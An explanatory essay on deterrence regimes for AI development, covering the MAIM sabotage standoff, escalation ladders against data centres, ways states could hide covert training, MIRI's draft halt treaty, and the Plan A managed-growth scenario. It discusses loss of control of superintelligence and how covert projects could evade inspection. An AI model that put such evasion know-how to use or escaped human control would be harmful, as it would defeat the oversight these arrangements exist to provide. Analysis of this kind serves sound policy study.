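# Why a deterrence regime for AI development is hard to keep stable

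## What it means to deter an AI project

Deterrence means keeping someone from acting by making them expect that the act will fail or do them more harm than good. States practised it long before nuclear weapons, but most of its vocabulary comes from the Cold War. Some researchers have recently proposed applying deterrence to artificial intelligence. They worry that a state with AI far more capable than anyone else's could dominate its rivals, or lose control of the system and harm everyone.

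A deterrence regime for AI would be a lasting arrangement in which states refrain from certain AI projects because they expect a damaging or disabling response. Two rivals who each expect the other to wreck any dangerous project have a regime of sorts, even if they never signed anything. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described such a standoff in 2025 and named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Other writers want a signed agreement with inspectors.

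### Denial and punishment

Around 1960 the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds of deterrence, and the field still uses his distinction. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment discourages it by threatening a penalty afterwards. A government faces deterrence by denial if it expects saboteurs to corrupt its AI training run or expects never to get the chips, and deterrence by punishment if it expects sanctions or a military reprisal once its project is discovered.

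Nuclear deterrence rests mostly on punishment. Neither superpower could stop the other's missiles, but each could count on having enough weapons left to answer. AI may not work that way. If a forbidden project succeeds and gives its owner a decisive advantage, the other states may no longer be able to punish anyone, and the planner who is weighing the project knows this. Punishment would then lose its force in exactly the case that the regime exists to prevent. (How big the prize would really be is in dispute.)

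Denial avoids that problem but comes with a deadline, because the response has to land before the project is finished. The deadline is the breakout time: the time from the start of a violation to a capability that others can no longer counter. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it means the time a country would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed for about a year. For a regime that relies on denial, the condition is simple to write down:

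time to notice + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

Suppose a project needs nine months to finish. If intelligence agencies take five months to notice it, leaders take three to agree on a response, and the operation takes two, the response comes a month too late.

Many people who worry about this condition are thinking of fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this intelligence recursion. Human researchers are limited in number and need sleep. If AI systems could do all of the research, progress that now takes years might take months, and the breakout time would also shrink, though nobody knows by how much.

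### What a regime needs

A deterrence regime for AI development needs a rule, a way to detect violations, a credible response to them, and a reason for each state to believe that its rivals will not act against it if it complies.

The rule may be a treaty clause or a red line, meaning an activity or threshold that a state says would provoke a response. A ban on training runs above a stated amount of computation is fairly easy to apply, but that amount is only loosely tied to danger. A ban on "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research autonomously, is much closer to what people fear. It is also much harder to apply, because developers already use AI systems in their research and the move from there to full autonomy is gradual, with no obvious place to draw a line.

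Detecting breaches relies partly on inspections and partly on what arms-control negotiators call national technical means, which are a state's own tools for watching others without their cooperation, such as satellites and signals interception. Either method can miss violations or raise false alarms by mistaking lawful activity for cheating. Monitors who accept weaker evidence as proof will miss fewer violations but accuse more innocent parties. Under a regime that enforces its rules by sabotage, a false alarm could lead to an attack on a lawful data centre.

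A credible response requires both the means and the will to carry it out. Few governments would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a training run. They would believe a threat of tariffs, but might decide that the AI project was worth the tariffs.

The economist Thomas Schelling insisted in the 1960s that deterrence requires assurance as well as threats, but assurance gets less attention. In his example, a threat to shoot someone if they take another step works only if they also believe you won't shoot if they stop. Similarly, a government that expects its rivals to sabotage, blockade or overtake it whatever it does gains nothing by holding back.

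These requirements interfere with each other. Inspection records that show where every chip is also serve as a target list. A sabotage capability that makes the threat credible gives the other side reason to fear an attack even while it complies.

### Chips, power, staff and copies

People who want to regulate AI focus on hardware because frontier systems, the most capable at any given time, need so much of it. Developers train them on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. The supply chain for these chips depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells.

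Because chips differ, analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents. One unit equals the power of one Nvidia H100, the chip used for many of the large models of 2023 and 2024. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3 × 10^26 operations. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts. Networking and cooling perhaps double that, bringing the total to roughly the average demand of 100,000 American homes. It is hard to draw that much power from a grid unnoticed.

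H100-equivalents are an imperfect measure of what a chip can do. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market under earlier American export limits. It has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so nearly seven H20s count as one H100-equivalent, but its memory supplies data faster than the H100's does. The count therefore understates how useful the H20 is for running a finished model, and a rule that capped H100-equivalents would underestimate what an owner of H20s could do.

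Engineers who have run training at this scale are also scarce, and their movements can reveal a project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

The comparison with nuclear weapons holds up fairly well so far, but it breaks down when we compare the products. Fissile material is heavy, dangerous to handle and slow to make, and an inspector can weigh it. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. A trained AI model is a file, and one with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in under five hours. Copying the file leaves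 the original in place, so a stock-take would not reveal a theft. The methods behind the model are even easier to move, since a researcher can remember many of them.

A stolen AI model still needs chips, and a thief with few chips can run only a few instances. This is the main reason proposals to control AI begin with hardware. But destroying a data centre does not destroy what its owner learned there, whereas a state that loses its enriched uranium has to enrich more.

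### Three kinds of breach

Secret defection means breaking the regime's rules while appearing to keep them. A state could do this through a covert project, an AI development effort that it hides from the other parties. It could hide the project in any of three quite different places.

The simplest way to hide an AI project is to run it in a secret data centre. The state must obtain chips, power, cooling and staff for an unreported building without being detected. The building can also be in another country. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting data centres overseas, and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. None of this breaks an AI treaty, because no such treaty exists.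 But even a perfect map of the data centres inside a country would not show its rivals how much computing power it can use.

A state could also do forbidden work at a declared site, a data centre or laboratory that its owner has reported to the other parties. Inspectors could count the right number of chips, and the owner could then use them to train a model above the permitted size or to run automated AI research labelled as ordinary commercial service. The heat detectable from outside the building may be much the same either way. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to learn something about what the chips compute, which the owner has commercial and military reasons to conceal.

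A regime might also ban research on methods that greatly reduce the computation needed for training, but a small team could pursue them with a few hundred chips in a university building. Satellites would not detect this work. If the team halved the computation needed for a given capability, a cap of 10^26 operations would permit what used to take 2 × 10^26, so the cap would become less restrictive without anyone exceeding it. A careful cheater would probably develop the more efficient method in a small laboratory first, so that the hidden data centre could be smaller.

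### Where things stand in December 2026

Any serious regime would have to include the United States and China, which have no agreement limiting AI development. They have only a dialogue and a plan for a hotline.

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). President Trump then received President Xi at the White House on 24 and 25 September. The meeting ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments did announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that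 the US text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes these measures with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and so lower the risk of accidental escalation. She argues that they are not arms control, since they restrain neither country's AI work and come with no verification or enforcement. That seems right, and even these modest measures are unfinished. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left open who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government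 would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on.

The two sides had agreed to hold their exchange on November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). As of early December, neither government appears to have published an account of the session, so it is unclear whether it took place or what it produced.

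Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The one new item came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue and told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks includes this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even if both leaders meant it, the agreement concerns the use of AI in war and does not limit what either country may build.

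Neither government wants to slow down. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). In Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology (VOA's report on military AI). He was softer that same week with Fox News, saying that he and Xi both want AI regulation for safety and will work together on reasonable rules (The Standard, *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*). The two statements are hard to reconcile, though neither endorses a slowdown. Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

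China's leaders talk more about the danger. Xi warned in June of a "loss of control" and has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control. But Beijing too has rejected calls to slow development, which it sees as an American attempt to lock in dominance, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment said in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. This is her interpretation of the government's motives, but the timing gives it some support. Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, had called for pacing AI development while keeping the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". China's Foreign Ministry answered that "narratives of threat" only disrupt global AI governance.

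Assurance is also scarce. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said that the United States was not pursuing "the strangulation of China" or regime change there, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Two weeks earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. China's Commerce Ministry said this violated what the two presidents had agreed and warned of countermeasures. If a Chinese official cited Colby's remarks to argue for restraint in AI, his colleagues could cite the chip rules in reply.

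## The case for stability through threats of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They claim that rivals such as the United States and China can restrain each other without a treaty or much trust, because each would expect the other to sabotage any attempt to dominate through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares training data, at the time.

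Others had already proposed attacking data centres to stop dangerous AI. In a 2023 *TIME* article, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants a halt to frontier AI, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) begins with his article. The air strikes he proposed would enforce a treaty, whereas under MAIM states would make the threat first and might or might not agree on a treaty later.

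### From a dangerous lead to a standoff

In this argument, a superintelligence is an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with the only one could design new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. The usual examples are missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, but *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of MAIM, stresses the pace of invention more than any one weapon. The most alarming possibility is a way to disarm a rival's nuclear forces, since those forces now protect weaker states from stronger ones.

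The owner might also lose control of its superintelligence, which would endanger everyone, including the owner's allies. So a rival has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails, and whatever the owner intends. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

The fear depends on a large gap opening between the leader and everyone else. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that it would. They put China only about six months behind the United States and think it could probably steal a model it couldn't build. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence recursion could turn a short lead into a huge one. If automated research ran ten times faster than today's research, a state that started six months before its rival would have done what now takes five years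 by the time the rival began.

Fear would not stop anyone unless rivals could also wreck the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think they can, because a frontier data centre stands above ground, where its owner cannot protect it from modern missiles. Burying it would add years to construction and take money away from chips, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get at it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax and that the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt.

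The possible attacks form an escalation ladder, a Cold War term for a series of steps that each raise the stakes. The first step is espionage, through which a state learns what its rival is building. The second is covert sabotage, which the victim may mistake for an ordinary technical failure, and the third is open cyberattack. Physical attack on a data centre or its power supply is a last resort. The step beyond that is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI.

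If every government expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for AI dominance, none has much reason to attempt one, because it would spend heavily on a data centre and then lose it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists, because data centres are already vulnerable and no negotiation was needed to make them so. The standoff would slow every side's progress toward superintelligence.

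States have sabotaged projects they feared. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases are weaker evidence about the United States and China, because Germany was already at war with the Allies, and neither Iran nor North Korea could retaliate on a comparable scale. North Korea also built nuclear weapons despite the sabotage.

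### Keeping the standoff steady

Nuclear deterrence needed maintenance, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same of MAIM. They propose several measures to keep it from sliding into war.

A government could misread an attack. If its engineers find an intruder's code in a failed training run, it may wonder whether the same intruder is inside its missile-warning system. A shared understanding of the escalation ladder should help it recognise a limited attack as limited. This requires each state to tell the others, at least roughly, what it would attack and in what order, and to know that the others are ready to carry out their own attacks.

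The advice on defence is that states should agree not to fortify their data centres. It draws on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted strict limits on missile defence. A superpower that could shoot down incoming missiles might risk striking first, because it would no longer fear retaliation, and its rival might attack before the defences were complete. On this reasoning, both were safer if both remained vulnerable. Burying a data centre would similarly protect it from attack, so rivals who saw the digging would have to sabotage the project soon or lose the chance.

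The comparison is sound but limited. The treaty lasted only until the United States left it in 2002, and data-centre security has more uses than missile defence. Interceptors do little except stop missiles, whereas guards and good software also keep out criminals and terrorists, as Hendrycks and colleagues want. Barnett and Scher conclude that MAIM largely requires a middle level of security, strong enough to stop thieves who aren't states but weak enough for rival states to look inside and interfere. That level seems hard for an operator to achieve, because a flaw that only an intelligence agency can exploit today may be for sale to a criminal gang next year.

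Companies could also upset the balance without meaning to. If they became very good at resisting hackers and covert saboteurs, their country's rivals could threaten them only with missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls this "a dangerously unstable situation". Hendrycks and colleagues want states to improve their cyber capabilities so that they need not turn to missiles.

In case sabotage escalates to missile strikes, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building large data centres in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with their missile silos. Fewer civilians would die in a strike, and the victim's government would feel less pressure to answer with a war. Remote sites would also make a strike easier to contemplate. This is partly intended, because MAIM depends on credible threats, and nobody believes a threat that is too terrible to carry out. But the policy would do more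 harm than good if leaders came to regard bombing a remote data centre as a minor step.

Threats work best on governments that weigh the consequences of their actions. A rogue regime or an extremist group with enough chips might not, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to stop chip smuggling. If fewer people control large amounts of computing power, states have fewer people to deter.

A false alarm could also lead to an attack on a lawful data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections, because a government that wants its rivals to leave its data centres alone has a reason to show what they are used for. They suggest using AI inspectors, since human inspectors could carry secrets home. The AI inspectors would examine the code on site and report only whether the owner was complying.

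*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, the magazine that Hendrycks edits, objects that such tools do not exist yet. Until they do, states have to rely largely on spying, which is hard to separate from theft. An agent who learns enough to judge how close a rival is to superintelligence may have learned enough to help his own country build it.

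Several of these measures make it easier to respond within the breakout time. Inspections help states notice sooner, an agreed escalation ladder helps them decide sooner, and unfortified data centres let them act sooner. Barnett and Scher add that states could lengthen the breakout time itself by dismantling data centres and chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. States that did this would be close to a disarmament agreement, and sabotage would mainly be a means of enforcing it.

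### The quarrel over the nuclear analogy

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang modelled the name MAIM on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Wildeford and Delaney think the comparison fails. They argue that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, that the victim can tell who launched it, that enough of the victim's weapons survive to make a devastating reply almost certain, and that each side knows all this about the other. Wildeford and Delaney count seven such conditions and doubt that AI meets any of them as well as nuclear weapons do. Some of their doubts concern vague red lines and poor visibility, but the most revealing debate has been about retaliation and attribution.

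Wildeford and Delaney point out that an advanced AI could imitate another country's methods, so the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish. Nobody knows whether the victim could still hit back. Sabotage might also fail, because the owner of a ruined data centre can rebuild it or move the training elsewhere.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard. MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM states act before a rival's project is finished, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur therefore needs no arsenal that can survive a first strike. The saboteur need not be identified either, because a government thinking of racing need only expect that somebody will wreck its project. (Critics say this penalty is too mild, because a state that holds back also gives up the project.)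 Nuclear deterrence has also had to last for generations, while MAIM only has to hold off superintelligence "for some years", until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

The reply mostly answers the objection about attribution. As a defender of MAIM noted in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, part of that objection was about attacks that AI systems carry out, while MAIM is about attacks on AI projects. A missile strike on a data centre, for example, would be easy to trace.

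But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line and that worse will follow. A rival that mistakes the sabotage for a software fault gets no warning. If it recognises the sabotage but can't tell who did it, it doesn't know whose line it crossed or whom to negotiate with, and it may blame the wrong country. So MAIM can do without attribution only where the damage alone is enough to stop the project.

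Retaliation is more difficult. A state can disable a data centre without an arsenal that would survive a nuclear attack. As the same commenter observed, a state that lost its own project could still sabotage the other side's, which removes some of the temptation to strike first. This assumes that its hackers don't depend on AI running in the data centre they have just lost. But the reply leaves open whether a state would dare to carry out the sabotage.

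Wildeford and Delaney argue that the biggest problem with MAIM's threats is that the target can threaten to retaliate against sabotage. They note that the first Trump administration said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader considering sabotage of an American project would have to take that into account.

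Suppose Chinese leaders saw a 30% chance that an American project would end in their country's domination, and a 50% chance that sabotage would prevent it. Sabotage would cut the risk of domination by 15 percentage points. If they thought a war with the United States would be equally bad, they should sabotage the project only if doing so added less than 15 points to the risk of war. Washington could try to push that added risk above 15 points by promising to retaliate, which costs much less than burying a data centre. The commenter called this "effective hardening" and conceded that it was plausible, though destabilising.

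Hendrycks and Khoja don't really deal with this. They cite American nuclear threats against cyberattackers as evidence that a vague red line can work, since no one has brought down the American power grid. But the example supports their opponents better, because if fear of nuclear retaliation keeps foreign hackers from attacking the grid, it may also keep them from attacking data centres. According to the survey *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Baum and colleagues had already suggested in 2022 that threats of retaliation could protect essential AI infrastructure and let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully.

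MAIM also relies on retaliation more than Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote of a "retaliatory response" in the original paper, and the top of their escalation ladder includes threats against assets unconnected with AI. Destroying those assets would punish a state without stopping its training run. In practice, MAIM is deterrence by denial while data centres are easy to disable, and it becomes more like deterrence by punishment once they are not. Wildeford and Delaney's questions about who would retaliate, and against whom, then matter again.

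A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centre would also be hard to believe, because carrying it out might be suicidal. Schelling addressed this problem by imagining two enemies in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to burn the place down, but each can make a fire more likely, and the other may back off. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, thinks this image describes the AI race in general better than the stable deterrence of the later Cold War does. The image also fits the upper rungs of MAIM's ladder fairly well, where threats can work but do so by making an accident more likely.

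The claim that MAIM only needs to hold for some years helps its case more. If a standoff has a 5% chance of breaking down each year, it has a 77% chance of lasting five years and a 13% chance of lasting forty. The 5% is invented, but with any steady yearly risk, a standoff is more likely to last a few years than several decades.

The threat of sabotage may weaken over time, however. Barnett and Scher ask whether states could keep sabotaging each other, since each attack shows the victim a weakness to fix and the usable methods might eventually run out. Developers might also learn to spread their training across many smaller sites. Inspections would have to be ready before the threat weakens. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to speed up inspections, because governments will not rush to open their data centres without a strong reason.

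That is plausible, but a threatened government could also move its project underground to protect it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state which fortified its project and refused to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions. But the state might do so only because it expected sabotage whatever it did. Even a government that complied with every demand would have reason to fortify its project if it still feared attack.

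### A version with shared off-switches

A multi-sovereign variant of MAIM would make the standoff less centred on two superpowers. States would set up an international organisation and move most frontier computing into a few monitored sites under its supervision. The organisation could punish violations in stages, first withdrawing access to the organisation's most advanced models and, for the most serious violations, cutting a state's overall computing power.

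Member states would have their own means of enforcement. A minority of them, perhaps 30%, could jointly switch off the computing equipment remotely, so in a body of 20 members any six could shut down a project. Individual states with the capability could still attack a site as a last resort, which is partly why the organisation would put the sites in remote areas.

In the original design, a state that wants to stop its rival after an ordinary violation has to break into or destroy something, and the rival may treat that as an act of war. Here the rival has agreed in advance to a procedure for switching its project off. If votes are recorded, it also knows who voted for the shutdown. The low voting threshold makes it hard for a superpower to protect a dangerous project by pressuring its allies, and it gives smaller countries a say that they don't have under ordinary MAIM. The members could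 also stop the organisation itself if someone took control of it or misused its computing power.

Because the threshold is low, six members with a grievance about trade could threaten to switch off everyone's AI, and the threat would grow stronger as economies came to depend on AI. Hackers would have reason to target the off-switches. A covert project would use chips without off-switches, so states would still need to find it and, if its owner refused to stop, attack it.

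It is also unclear how the arrangement would begin. The United States has the most computing power and would have to place most of it under an organisation whose other members could vote to turn it off. Supporters suggest that European states, including nuclear-armed France and Britain, could press the United States to join by announcing in advance what kinds of AI development would make them intervene. That would mean threatening an ally whose nuclear forces are many times larger than theirs.

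## The case for a verified and enforced agreement

Under MAIM, each government decides for itself where the red lines are, whether a rival has crossed one, and how to respond. Supporters of a negotiated agreement think this leaves too much to guesswork. An agreement could set numerical limits, provide for inspections to check them, and specify the steps a state must take before it attacks. It would also give governments that comply a way to prove it.

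The threat of force would remain under such an agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They made the threat explicit because, they argue, deterrence works better when everyone knows what will provoke a response. Their treaty would halt progress toward superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead proposes that the United States and China let AI improve at a pace they set together. The two designs rely on much the same inspections, but a country that cheated would have a very different chance of success under each.

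### A halt

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI expect superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction, but they argue that even a 10% chance of this would justify a halt. They offer their 15 articles as an illustration and call their numbers guesses.

The United States and China would join first and make up the Executive Council that runs the agreement. The Council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate inspections and keep the records. Other countries would have to join afterwards. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for somebody else to catch up.

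Members could keep buying AI chips and running existing models under supervision, while outsiders would normally get neither chips nor the machines that make them. MIRI argues that a coalition with this much control over chips could deter the countries that stayed out. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

The draft's central rule limits the computation used in training. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 90 days performs about 300 times as many operations as the upper limit allows. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used about three times the limit, so developers would have to train with less computation than they already use. Scher and colleagues set the limit this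 low because nobody can tell before training what a model will be able to do.

Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 operations. Many of their files are public, so no government could recall them.

To get permission for a training run, a developer would show inspectors the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, on site, after checking that the code used only techniques from an approved list. Each superpower could therefore block any medium-sized training run in the other's territory, although the Technical Body could ease the rules for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.

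Such an agreement works only if inspectors know where the chips are. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would therefore have to be kept in a registered facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might own that many. These chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a group that stayed just under the threshold could hardly train a forbidden model.

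Under the draft, a cluster must also be registered if its chips together have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would cover clusters of chips like the H20. Fourteen H20s, with 96 gigabytes each, would exceed the threshold even though they amount to only about two H100-equivalents.

Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, register them and move the small ones into larger facilities. Big data centres could stay where they are, and private owners could keep their chips. After that, governments would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the Council could cap annual production to prevent stockpiling.

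The 120 days look optimistic. According to an appendix to the same draft, governments would register clusters of 10,000 or more chips on the first day, clusters of 100 by about the hundredth day, and clusters of 16 only in the second year. For more than a year, then, a rival could not easily tell whether a state was hiding small clusters or still looking for them.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods would otherwise undo the limits on chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. To give the same protection, the threshold of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year, fewer than two after the second, and less than a single chip after the third, so inspectors would soon have to look at home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the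 design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

Members would therefore prohibit or closely monitor research on more efficient or more capable general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing prohibited work. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Inspectors could interview former AI researchers, track where they work, and work on site at companies that used to build frontier models.

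The restrictions on research are the least finished part of the draft, and MIRI concedes that it has no good working definition of restricted research yet. Chip limits would not make up for this, because early research that MIRI cites found that developers had tested about two-thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide.

### How the halt would be enforced

A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the accuser was not satisfied, it could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. Penalties would begin with trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, members could sabotage the offending project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to publish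 its reasons, say what would make it stop, and stop once the project had ended.

Other members would promise in advance not to treat a justified attack as aggression and not to retaliate. This addresses MAIM's problem with threats of retaliation, but a nuclear power might not keep its promise if missiles were hitting its data centres.

The United States and China could each block a challenge inspection of their own sites, because such an inspection requires the agreement of the whole Executive Council, and they are its only members at first. Either could also block a formal finding that it had broken the rules. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Copying that rule would solve much of the problem, and the draft already guards against harassment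 by limiting each country to 20 such inspections a year.

As the agreement stands, a superpower that suspected the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services and on the article that lets any member act alone on credible evidence. That is fairly close to MAIM, but the suspicious government would at least know much more than under MAIM, because it would have a register of chips and its own people at declared sites. It could also learn something from a refused inspection.

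A member could leave after giving a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters. The others could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that few governments would accept such terms today. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) outlines a gradual route instead. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would track the chips within its borders. Later they would open secure channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate limits. The incident channel the two governments announced in September would fit into the early stages of this plan.

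### Signing and cheating

MIRI says its researchers designed the agreement to deal with governments that sign it and then secretly continue developing AI while others hold back. They do not expect any single check to catch a violator. Sales records and satellite images would reveal many hidden chips, the United States and China would run their own intelligence efforts alongside the inspectors, and whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad.

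Some chips would still escape monitoring. The post's guess is between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, though it stresses that nobody knows. Even 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in little more than a day, so a covert project could easily break the treaty's training limit. MIRI hopes that the project would be too small to reach superintelligence, and that it would shrink as its chips wore out and it failed to replace them.

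If the checks proved too weak, MIRI expects governments to demand stronger ones. Leaders who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone would tell a suspected violator to prove its innocence or lose its data centres, which the post calls "verification at gunpoint". This is a reasonable answer to people who doubt that states would accept intrusive inspections, but it depends on both governments continuing to believe this about superintelligence, possibly for decades. A new leader who privately decided that the danger was exaggerated would see the halt as a chance to get ahead while others complied.

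A halt would also make it harder to judge how dangerous a covert project had become, since nobody would be doing comparable work in the open. One suggestion is that the international authorities run a "shadow" project with as many chips as they think a covert project might have. MIRI's author is undecided, because the shadow project might build the very AI the treaty is supposed to prevent.

### Managed growth

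The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, was already known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about an uncontrolled race. It calls the new scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation rather than a forecast. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario but does not speak for the group, summarized it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

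The two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones. They would put nearly all the chips in licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each country could audit the other. These measures resemble MIRI's draft, but companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training and selling better models inside the whitesites. A ceiling would limit the models' capabilities, and both governments would raise it at the same time and by the same amount.

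By the mid-2030s, the models would match the most brilliant humans. The governments would then cap capabilities at that level and put vast numbers of them to work on making superintelligence safe. Guards, inspectors and other AI systems would watch these models in case they were untrustworthy. Other countries would follow the rules in return for access to the models and a share of the wealth.

That wealth could upset the balance. In Alexander's example, if the American and Chinese economies started out equal and grew by 150% and 100% a year respectively, the American economy would be nine times the size of the Chinese one after ten years. Plan A would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that both sides monitor.

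Alexander thinks China would accept the deal because it is behind and would prefer an enforced tie to losing. The same reasoning makes the deal harder to sell in Washington, where officials such as Bessent regard an American lead as a defence. In the scenario, a series of alarming AI releases changes the president's mind. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview about the plan, report that its authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%.

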